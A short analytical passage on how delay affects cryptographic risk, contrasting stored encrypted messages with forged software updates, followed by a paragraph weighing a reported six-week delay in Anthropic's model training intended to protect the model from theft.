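The value of a delay also depends on what the cryptography protects. An attacker can save encrypted messages now and read them once a method for breaking the encryption becomes available, so for many of these messages delay only postpones the harm. To forge a software update, an attacker needs the method while devices still accept the old signatures. Delay can prevent this attack completely if every device stops accepting those signatures before the method becomes available.

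Anthropic's training delay gives the company time to protect a future model from theft, but it does not fix flaws in anyone else's software or stop rivals from training their own models. The delay is six weeks, much shorter than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail the frontier. It will reduce the risk of theft only if Anthropic's security is much better when training begins in January than it was in November.
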